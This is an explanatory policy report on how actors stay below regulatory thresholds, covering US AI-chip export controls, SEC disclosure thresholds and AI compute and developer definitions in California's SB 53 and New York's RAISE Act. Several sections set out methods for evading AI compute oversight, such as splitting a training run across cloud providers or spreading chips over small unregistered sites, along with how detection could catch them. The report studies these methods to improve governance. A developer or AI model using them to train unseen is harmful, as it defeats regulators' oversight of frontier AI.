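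The government collects its 25% through a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips pass through the United States, where Nvidia pays the tariff, before going to China.

Case-by-case review also gives officials more discretion. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

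Washington approved AI chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

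### What the performance limits achieved

The 2023 limits cut by about 85% the processing power of the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy without a licence, from a total processing performance of 15,800 for the H800 to 2,368 for the H20. A company that wanted the raw processing power of 1,000 H100s needed about 6,700 H20s, plus the electricity, space and connections to run them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

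Chinese manufacturers could not quickly fill the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. That is a third of the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Separate American controls on chip-making equipment also restricted Huawei's output, so the performance limits do not fully explain the gap.

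The limits were much less effective in their first year, when Chinese companies could freely buy the H800, and the chips they bought that year kept working after the law changed.

### Subsidiaries and neighbouring plants

Other American controls depend on who the buyer is. The bureau's Entity List names foreign companies to which exporters cannot sell specified goods without a licence, but a listed company's subsidiary is a separate legal person and can stay off the list. The bureau listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

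In September 2025 the bureau issued a general rule extending the restrictions to any company in which listed companies hold a combined stake of at least 50%. If one listed company owns 30% of a supplier and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the restrictions apply even if the supplier itself is not listed. If the second owner reduces its stake to 19%, the total falls to 49% and the restrictions no longer apply automatically.

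The rule was in force for only about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. China likewise extended a suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months and linked the decision to the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). For now, exporters to unlisted subsidiaries are back under the old rule, and listed companies know which ownership threshold may return.

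American rules restrict equipment for facilities in China that make advanced chips but let plants making older kinds import much more freely, so it matters whether connected buildings count as one plant. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, had linked a restricted plant in Shanghai to a less restricted neighbour by a bridge that could carry silicon wafers. If the two buildings operate as one production line, equipment delivered lawfully to the less restricted plant can help the other make advanced chips. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to treat such a physical connection as a warning sign.

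A Chinese chip designer can also order from a manufacturer abroad, perhaps through a company in a third country. Contract manufacturers must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. A November 2026 rule reduced the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

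### Computing rented abroad

Since 2023, a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China has faced a presumption of denial for restricted chips, wherever it wants them delivered. Squire Patton Boggs explained that a related control aimed to stop such companies from setting up servers in other countries and continuing to train models there. The January 2026 rule left this policy in place, with the odd result that a Chinese company can now get case-by-case review for H200s for a data centre in China, but the bureau will normally refuse if the company wants them for its own data centre in Malaysia.

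These rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power on someone else's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. It requires a licence to supply restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence then, and centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain one.

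The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. At 16-bit precision, that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 386 days. A Chinese developer could rent a useful amount of computing power from one data centre without triggering the rule, but would struggle to train a frontier-scale model there in a reasonable time.

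The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users, because it does not consider them the same security threat. The chips that run these systems can also train other models, so the exemption depends on the data centre's operator knowing what customers use the chips for.

Dividing chips between buildings does not by itself avoid the rule, which adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 500 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites, the combined TPP is 15.8 million and the rule applies. Unlinked sites would count separately at 7.9 million each, below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether the rule might combine them, and to consider separating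 the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

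## Shareholder counts, ownership stakes and company size in securities law

The export rules on subsidiaries and linked data centres depend on which companies or buildings count as one. Similar questions have come up in American securities law since the 1960s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, enforces thresholds based on how many shareholders a company has, how much of a company one investor owns, and how much of a company's stock outsiders hold. Companies and investors that cross a threshold must publish information or pay for extra checks, and some go to considerable trouble to stay below it.

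### One vehicle, one shareholder

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish regular financial reports. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act extends this duty to private companies with many shareholders. Until 2012, it applied to a company with more than $10 million in assets and at least 500 holders "of record" of one class of shares. A holder of record is whoever appears on the company's list of shareholders. Search Engine Land explained that beneficial owners, the people who gain or lose money on the shares, did not count unless they were on that list.

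The SEC's Rule 12g5-1, which dates from 1965, sets out how to count a company's holders of record. A corporation, partnership, trust or other organisation normally counts as one holder, however many people have money in it (eCFR, *Definition of securities “held of record”*). This makes counting easy, because a company can read its own list of holders but often cannot see inside a fund. However, the count is a poor guide to the number of investors, because most people now hold shares through a broker. Allison Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said in 2021 that the number of record holders usually had no meaningful relationship to the number of actual investors.

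In January 2011 Goldman Sachs planned to sell its wealthy clients up to $1.5 billion of shares in Facebook, which was still private. The clients would invest through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a legal entity set up to hold a single investment. Fortune (2011) reported that the vehicle might count as one investor even if it pooled money from thousands of clients. In that case, if Facebook had 450 holders of record and 2,000 clients joined, its count would rise to 451 instead of 2,450.

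Rule 12g5-1 counters such arrangements by counting every beneficial owner as a holder of record if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the form of holding serves "primarily to circumvent" Section 12(g). The rule corrects the count but does not punish anyone for setting one up, whereas another American law makes it a crime to split a cash deposit to avoid a bank's report.

Both conditions are hard to prove. The word "primarily" protects a vehicle that has another plausible purpose, and Goldman's had one. In Knowledge at Wharton, the finance professor Marshall Blume suggested that Facebook might simply have chosen the cheapest way to raise a fairly small sum, since large institutions have too much money to bother with small deals. The SEC would also have had to show what Facebook knew about a vehicle that Goldman designed. According to Fortune, the SEC was already asking whether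 every investor in such funds should count, but it never ruled on Goldman's plan.

A different rule, which then barred companies from advertising private share offerings, stopped the American sale because newspapers had covered the offering widely. Goldman withdrew the offer from its American clients on 17 January, citing the media attention (Primack, 2011, *Goldman Sachs*). Clients abroad still bought $1 billion of shares. Facebook expected to pass 500 holders that year anyway, and it listed on the stock market in May 2012.

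A month before the listing, Congress raised the threshold. A private company now has to register once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited investors", meaning people who pass a test of wealth or income. Employees who received their shares as pay no longer count. According to an SEC staff study that Widener Law summarised, about 87% of the companies that had been reporting because of Section 12(g) would have fallen below the new threshold, and so would have had no need to avoid it.

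Congress had also asked the SEC whether it needed new powers against circumvention. Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report on Authority to Enforce Exchange Act Rule* (2012) records that the staff thought the existing powers were adequate and that the higher threshold might give companies less reason to circumvent the rule. There was little evidence for this view, because the SEC and private litigants had rarely invoked the provision and courts had hardly interpreted it. Widener Law also pointed out that the new limit on non-accredited investors makes circumvention harder to detect, since a vehicle can conceal how many such investors it has.

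### Pooled vehicles for shares in AI companies

Vehicles like Goldman's are now common in the market for private AI companies' shares. QOSHE's *Inside The Murky Market Selling Pre-IPO SpaceX And OpenAI Shares* (2026), originally a Forbes article, described them as a "regulatory workaround" that helps companies stay private without disclosing their finances. If a company has 1,500 direct holders and ten vehicles of 300 investors each, 4,500 people have money in it, but it has only 1,510 holders of record because each vehicle counts as one.

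Some investment vehicles own shares only through other vehicles. Garfinkle (2026), in *As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning*, reported that two or three layers are normal and that many buyers do not know who owns the actual shares. Investors trade units in the vehicle, so the company's shareholder list stays the same, and the company often has no say in the trade. Estimates of the American market in second-hand shares of venture-backed companies ranged from $62.5 billion to $120.9 billion in 2025, and a substantial portion of the sales went through vehicles.

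The two largest private AI developers have tried to stop such vehicles from acquiring their shares. OpenAI (2025) warned that any direct or indirect transfer of its equity without written consent is void. Anthropic (2026) does not allow SPVs to acquire its stock at all. But Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) found that many SPVs claimed to have access to Anthropic shares, and that some had filed papers with the SEC. Others sign a contract with an authorised shareholder, who keeps the shares and passes on the gains. Axios considered these contracts nearly impossible for a company to police.

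These policies are evidence that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relied on vehicles to stay under 2,000 holders. The vehicles can still keep the count low, because an authorised shareholder who has promised the gains to 300 strangers is one holder of record. The anti-circumvention provision would probably not change this. Anthropic knows that such funds exist, since it has published a warning about them, but they seem designed to get around the company's own transfer restrictions rather than Section 12(g).

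A listed company has to report regardless of how many shareholders it has, so the number soon stops mattering for a company that is preparing to list. Anthropic's filing for a listing was public by October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

### Swaps and undeclared groups in the CSX case

Section 13(d) of the same act deals with investors who quietly build up a large stake in a listed company. Anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of its voting shares must disclose the stake and any plans for the company. A beneficial owner here is someone who can vote the shares or decide when to sell them. Investors who agree to act together count as one "group", so three funds with 2% each cross the threshold if they have such an agreement, but not if they are merely buying the same stock.

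Two hedge funds, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI) and 3G Capital Partners, tested both parts of this definition when they sought seats on the board of CSX, an American railway company. They owned about 9% of its shares outright and had exposure to another 11% through cash-settled swaps, according to *Question Over Cash-Settled Derivatives Remains Unresolved* (2011), a post on a blog about activist investing.

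A cash-settled total return swap gives a fund the profit or loss on shares it does not own. Suppose a fund and a bank sign a swap on 1 million shares at $40 each. If the price rises to $46, the bank pays the fund $6 million, and if it falls to $37, the fund pays the bank $3 million. The fund also pays the bank interest. The bank usually buys 1 million shares to offset its gains and losses on the swap. The fund has no right to vote those shares, but it knows the bank probably holds them. It can hope the bank votes the way it wants, or try to buy the shares when the swap ends.

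CSX sued in 2008, arguing that the funds should have disclosed the swaps and had formed a group long before they admitted it. The trial court agreed on both points. On the swaps, it relied on Rule 13d-3(b), which covers anyone who uses a contract or other device to avoid becoming a beneficial owner as part of a scheme to evade disclosure. TCI had spread its swaps among eight banks so that none of them would have to report a stake above 5%. SEC staff had advised a narrower reading, under which the rule would apply only if an investor meant to create a false appearance of not owning the shares. The court did not decide whether an ordinary swap makes a fund the beneficial owner of the bank's shares.

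The court found that the group existed by 13 February 2007 at the latest, according to Midpage's *CSX Corp. v. Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2011). The funds disclosed it about ten months after that date. The judge prohibited future violations but let the funds vote the shares they had bought in the meantime, and four of their five candidates won seats.

The appeal decision came in July 2011, three years after the vote. Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Rules on Formation of Groups* explains that the judges disagreed about the swaps and left that question open. They considered only the shares the funds owned outright. According to Orrick's *Appellate Court Decides CSX Total Return Swap Case*, they held that a group breaks the rule only if its outright holdings exceed 5% before it files its disclosure. The trial court had not established clearly enough whether the funds had agreed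 to act together on those shares, so the appeal judges sent the case back.

They also explained that the funds could keep their votes because shareholders still had enough time to consider the late disclosure before voting, according to Justia's *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt., et al* (2011). This reasoning makes sense if the rule exists only to inform voters, but it does not help people who sold their shares to the funds during the ten months without knowing who was buying.

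Morgan Lewis expected the judges' disagreement to pressure the SEC to write a rule on swaps. In 2022 the SEC proposed to treat some holders of cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners, but in 2023 it instead issued guidance on how the existing rules apply. Whether a swap crosses the 5% threshold therefore still depends largely on its terms and the investor's intent.

### The disclosure deadline and Musk's Twitter shares

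For decades, investors who acquired more than 5% of a company's shares had ten days to disclose their stake, and they could lawfully keep buying before they did. News of a large new shareholder often raises the share price, so each day of delay can save the buyer money at the sellers' expense. Activist investors defend the delay by arguing that cheap early purchases pay for the work of challenging bad managers. In October 2023 the SEC shortened the deadline to five business days.

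Elon Musk missed even the old deadline, according to the SEC. His stake in Twitter passed 5% on 14 March 2022, so his report was due on 24 March. Under the present rule it would have been due on 21 March. He disclosed the stake on 4 April, and Twitter's share price rose by about 27% that day. According to California Insider, the SEC alleged that his stake had grown to more than 9% by then, and that he had underpaid by at least $150 million for shares bought after the report was due.

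If the allegations are true, this was an open breach that involved no structure like TCI's swaps. The SEC sued in January 2025, and Musk failed to have the case dismissed in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Musk's trust to pay $1.5M to settle SEC's Twitter disclosure case* (2026). The two sides settled three months later. Under the terms described in the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026), a trust in Musk's name would pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC would drop its claims against Musk personally.

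The $1.5 million penalty was 1% of what Musk had allegedly saved. Musk's lawyer said that the SEC had asked for more than $200 million in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026). Yet the penalty was the largest the SEC had ever obtained for a violation of Section 13(d) alone (The Next Web, 2026). An investor who expects to save tens of millions of dollars by filing late has little reason to fear penalties of that size.

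Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on 8 July 2026, which closed the case. She had serious misgivings, but thought a court could reject such a deal only if it was so unreasonable that it would make a mockery of the court. She wrote that whether the government had done enough was a question "for our citizenry to decide at the ballot box" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### Companies that stay just below a size threshold

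Lawsuits show how a few investors avoided a rule. To find out how many companies avoid one, researchers need a threshold with hundreds of companies near it. Several American rules have such a threshold because they exempt companies with a small public float, which is the market value of the shares held by outsiders, not by directors or controlling owners. If a company has 10 million shares worth $12 each and insiders own 4 million of them, its public float is $72 million.

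The best-studied threshold is a float of $75 million. Above it, Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires an outside auditor to check the company's internal financial controls. Congress passed SOX in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. A company can avoid the expense of the audit by keeping its float at or below $75 million. If the insiders in the example sold 500,000 shares to the public, the float would rise to $78 million and the company would need the audit.

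Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, looked for signs that exempt companies were deliberately staying small. Compared with a control group, these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares in outsiders' hands. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. Bad news lowers the share price and therefore the float, so managers who wanted to stay exempt had a reason to announce it.

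Bunching analysis measures avoidance from the number of companies on each side of the threshold. Researchers first estimate how many companies would have each level of float if the rule did not exist, usually by drawing a smooth curve through the numbers further from the threshold. The excess mass is the number of companies just below the threshold minus the number that the curve predicts. In this invented example, the threshold is $75 million:

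| Public float | Companies predicted | Companies observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65–70 million | 96 | 95 | −1 |
| $70–75 million | 92 | 114 | +22 |
| $75–80 million | 88 | 67 | −21 |
| $80–85 million | 84 | 84 | 0 |

There are 22 more companies just below the $75 million threshold than the curve predicts, and almost as many are missing just above it. The curve predicts 88 companies between $75 million and $80 million, or 17.6 for every million dollars. If the 22 extra companies all came from immediately above the threshold, their floats would otherwise have reached about $76.25 million (22 ÷ 17.6 = 1.25), so the companies that reduced their floats the most gave up about $1.25 million of float to avoid the rule.

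To estimate the rule's cost, we also have to assume how much each dollar of lost float costs a company in fees and missed opportunities. If it costs 50 cents, avoiding the rule was worth up to $625,000 to the company. At $3, that rises to $3.75 million, and the evidence from the 22 companies is consistent with either amount.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied the method to three rules with size exemptions. According to Columbia Business School, they compared companies' sizes with those in the years before each rule, which makes an older cause of the bunching less likely. To estimate costs, they assumed that companies reduce their float by changing their mix of debt and shares, and weigh the harm from doing so against the cost of the regulation. In this model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), a rule that costs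 nothing causes no bunching.

Ewens and colleagues found significant bunching at all three thresholds. The published version of their paper put the cost of the cheapest rule at 1.2% of a company's market value. The working paper estimated the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% for the median public company, which would be $20.5 million for a company worth $500 million. Even so, these costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

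Dharmapala, at the University of Chicago, used bunching to study only the $75 million threshold. Companies near it reduced their float by about $1.7 million, which was consistent with a long-run audit cost of $4 million to $6 million. Dharmapala's later paper, *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found no bunching from 1993 to 2002, before the audit rule existed, and a modest amount from 2003 to 2009. Bunching almost vanished from 2010 to 2015, although Congress had made the small companies' exemption permanent in 2010. In the later paper, Dharmapala doubted that the rule was as burdensome as companies claimed, but cautioned that bunching alone cannot establish a rule's cost, because nobody can observe what companies spend on managing their float.

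The method has other limits. In the invented example, 114 companies are just below the threshold and about 92 of them would have been there anyway, but the method cannot identify which 22 or so moved. It also cannot distinguish a company that cancelled a new factory from one whose director bought some shares, although the first harms the public far more. Companies that never list their shares because of the rules are missing from the data.

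Bunching analysis would be of little use for AI rules, because only about a dozen developers are large enough to come near the main thresholds. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the number expected, so a prediction of 92 companies could easily be off by about 10, and an excess of 22 stands out. If the curve predicted one AI developer just below a compute or revenue threshold, three or more would appear there by chance about 8% of the time. Researchers would also struggle to draw the curve, because the sizes of training runs and companies change so much from year to year. With so few developers, a regulator would learn more by reading each one's training plans and internal messages and asking why a run stopped where it did.

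## Splitting training runs and companies in AI rules

Even a regulator with only a dozen developers to watch has to know which computing work and which companies to count together. A developer could train one model through several cloud accounts, spread its chips over many small sites, or move the work into a separate company. Whether this helps it avoid a rule depends on how the rule defines a single training run, computing cluster or company.

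### One training run, several cloud accounts

California and the EU both add up the compute used to train a model, so dividing the work between cloud accounts does not change the total. But each cloud company sees only the jobs on its own machines. If cloud companies had to report large jobs, a developer could keep each job below the reporting threshold and never declare the total. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this "compute structuring", after structuring, the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid a report.

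A developer could train a model partway with one provider and continue with another. It could also split the job across several providers at once, or disguise training as other work, such as weather forecasting. Seferis and Fist considered switching providers partway the simplest and cheapest method, because the technical work hardly changes.

One plan for detecting split training runs assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier model training. These companies would verify their customers' identities, record basic measurements of each job, and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Apart from the sharing, cloud companies already do most of this, and they would not need to read a customer's code or data.

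Each provider would measure a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds the threshold for any of these would be flagged as "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggested flagging jobs from 10^24. A second procedure would then add up the operations in a customer's flagged jobs if the jobs follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, the customer would be inspected.

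Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among four providers. Each job is 3 × 10^25 operations, well under the legal threshold but 30 times the flagging level of 10^24, so all four count towards the total and the developer is caught. To keep every job below the flagging level, the developer would have to split the run into more than 120 jobs.

The procedure also checks speed, with a threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly the top speed of 1,070 H100s. A developer could stay below this, but its model would be badly out of date when finished. The check would also trigger needless inspections, for example if a company uses 2,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions. Seferis and Fist accepted some of these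 because few companies can afford computing on this scale.

Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real or simulated jobs. They argued from their assumptions that it would catch every form of structuring they had listed, except one in which the parts of a model train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. For disguised jobs, they argued that fake activity can only add to the measurements. The method also needs providers to know which accounts have the same owner, and it does not cover developers that use their own data centres. The paper shows that structuring is feasible but gives no example of a developer that has done it.

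### One cluster, many small sites

A large data centre is hard to hide because satellites can photograph it and it uses a lot of electricity. In May 2026 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study of whether developers could train AI without such a data centre. Rahman considers a wealthy developer that spreads its chips over many sites, each too small to require registration, and connects them by ordinary internet lines.

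Rahman tested this against the strictest proposal in the literature, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman estimated the costs with a simulator based on published experiments, without training a model. In those experiments, copies of a model trained separately and combined their updates only occasionally, so the sites needed much less bandwidth than usual. The simulator allowed up to 740 days for training.

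| Threshold | Cost of hardware | Compute needed for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how much quality the developer would lose because small sites have too little memory for the model size that would best use so much compute. At California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that a single large site could match with about a fifth of the compute. At 10^25 FLOP, spreading out the hardware roughly triples the cost.

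Rahman concluded that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using hardware that falls below every proposed monitoring threshold, although the extra cost makes this unattractive today. Under the laws now in force, this is a detection problem rather than a loophole, because a developer that hid such a run and ignored its duties would clearly be breaking the law.

President Biden's executive order did have a threshold for clusters, at 10^20 operations per second, but it was far too high to reveal every large run. A cluster just below the threshold, running at 40% of its top speed, could have completed 10^26 operations in about 29 days, although the developer would still have had to report the run itself.

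The cost estimates are uncertain, especially for the largest runs. The biggest published model trained in this way, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman applied them to thousands.

The 740-day figure also holds only if a treaty has already slowed progress in AI. At today's pace, Rahman's formula implies that a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Finishing in that time would take at least five times as much hardware, which raises the cost of reaching the EU threshold from $31 million to more than $160 million.

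Rahman disagrees with Seferis and Fist about whether internet traffic would reveal such a developer. Seferis and Fist expected the sites to exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, but the distributed models they cited had at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has about 72 billion, and its developers compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality. Rahman rated traffic monitoring as nearly useless and rejected limits on internet speed because they would burden everyone else.

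Rahman recommended a register of AI chips, ideally with technology that lets officials verify each chip's location. Most chips already in use lack this technology, so a register would take years to become fully effective. Registration should depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Secretly training a 10^25 FLOP model would then cost about 50% more and require roughly five times as many sites, which would mean more purchases to trace and more employees who might talk. Rahman therefore also recommended inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers, though he expected whistleblowing to work poorly against a government that was hiding its own training.

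### Which companies count as one developer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define developers in almost the same words. The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with additional duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controller.

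Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue sets up a research subsidiary that sells nothing and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The subsidiary is still a large developer, because the aggregation rule counts the revenue of the parent that controls it.

However, the rule adds together only the affiliates' revenue, not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and passes it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person" has used, and read literally, neither subsidiary has used enough to qualify. California could answer that the parent trained the model through both of them. New York would have a stronger argument, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) includes a "group of persons acting in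 concert" in its definition of a person.

A spin-off is harder to judge. If the parent gives the laboratory's shares to its own shareholders and keeps no control, the two companies stop being affiliates and the parent's $2 billion no longer counts, unless one founder controls both. Neither law says what percentage of the shares amounts to control, so a parent that keeps 40% and remains the laboratory's only customer could argue that it has control or that it doesn't. It is also unclear whether a laboratory spun off in March has to count the revenue of a parent that was its affiliate for the whole previous year.

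The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone who has a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years. Developers must file again whenever a frontier model changes owner. This would help officials notice a spin-off, but the new company would not have to file if it was too small to count as a large developer.

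A well-funded new company can avoid the duties of a large developer without restructuring. A startup could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before it has any customers. Because investment is not revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, unless an investor with enough revenue controlled it. In California it would still have to publish basic information about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, those duties would begin only in 2028.

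New York's original law would have covered this startup. It applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York then adopted California's revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the class of large developers. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The aim is for "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced companies, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

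Large developers must register under the RAISE Act by 1 January 2027. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that wrongly decides it is not large will not register, and the state will have to discover the mistake. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and other penalties can be added.

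### Buying the people and the technology, but not the company

Merger law also depends heavily on control, and several large AI deals have tested it. In the United States, companies must notify the government of large acquisitions of shares or assets and wait before completing them. A non-exclusive licence does not normally trigger this duty, because the owner keeps the technology and can license it to others. Hiring people does not count as acquiring assets. A large company can therefore license a startup's technology, hire its leaders and leave the startup in existence, all without notifying the government.

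Microsoft made such a deal with the AI developer Inflection in March 2024. It hired most of Inflection's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. That August, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its two founders in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq, announced in December 2025, was worth $17 billion according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), and $20 billion according to other reports. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross.

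The structure of these deals is documented, but the claim that the companies chose it to avoid review is only an allegation. In 2024, news organisations reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether the Inflection deal was structured for that purpose, and in 2025 they reported that the Justice Department was investigating the same question about the Character.AI deal. The Justice Department also opened an investigation into the Groq deal soon after its announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek a fine, but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

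Under the anti-avoidance rule in American merger rules, officials must disregard any device used to avoid notification and look at the substance of the transaction. Proving that Nvidia used such a device would be difficult. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control, so officials would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger. Nvidia can reply that Groq still exists and that engineers are free to change jobs. Both points can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did. Nvidia's public defence, that the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers, does not address why the company chose this structure.

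European authorities were more willing to treat the Inflection deal as a merger. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the staff and know-how Microsoft had acquired were enough to bring the deal under its merger powers. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The authority could review the deal despite its form because British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business.

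The European Commission also considered the deal a merger in substance, but Inflection's revenue was too low to meet the EU's ordinary thresholds for merger review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an unrelated case, that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. The Commission therefore never decided whether the deal harmed competition. That November, Germany's competition authority likewise found that the deal was a merger but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review it.

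A licence-and-hire deal could also keep a model outside the stricter duties in SB 53. Suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue trains a frontier model, then licenses it to a company with $50 billion in revenue, which also hires the startup's leaders. The startup is still not a large developer, because the larger company does not control it and so their revenues are not combined. The larger company does not take on the stricter duties for this model either, because it did not train it. If the hired team later trains a successor there with more than 10^26 operations, the full duties apply to the new model.

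## Who decides that a model is dangerous enough, and what a halt then requires

A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is harder to establish than a developer's compute or revenue, which an outsider with the right records can add up. Capability thresholds therefore depend more on judgement, usually that of the company that built the model. The company writes the threshold into its own safety framework, tests the model, interprets the results and carries out the response. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but lets them choose the wording.

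OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That same person appoints the group's members and can act without them. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may give an opinion but cannot block a release.

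### When a company cannot rule a danger out

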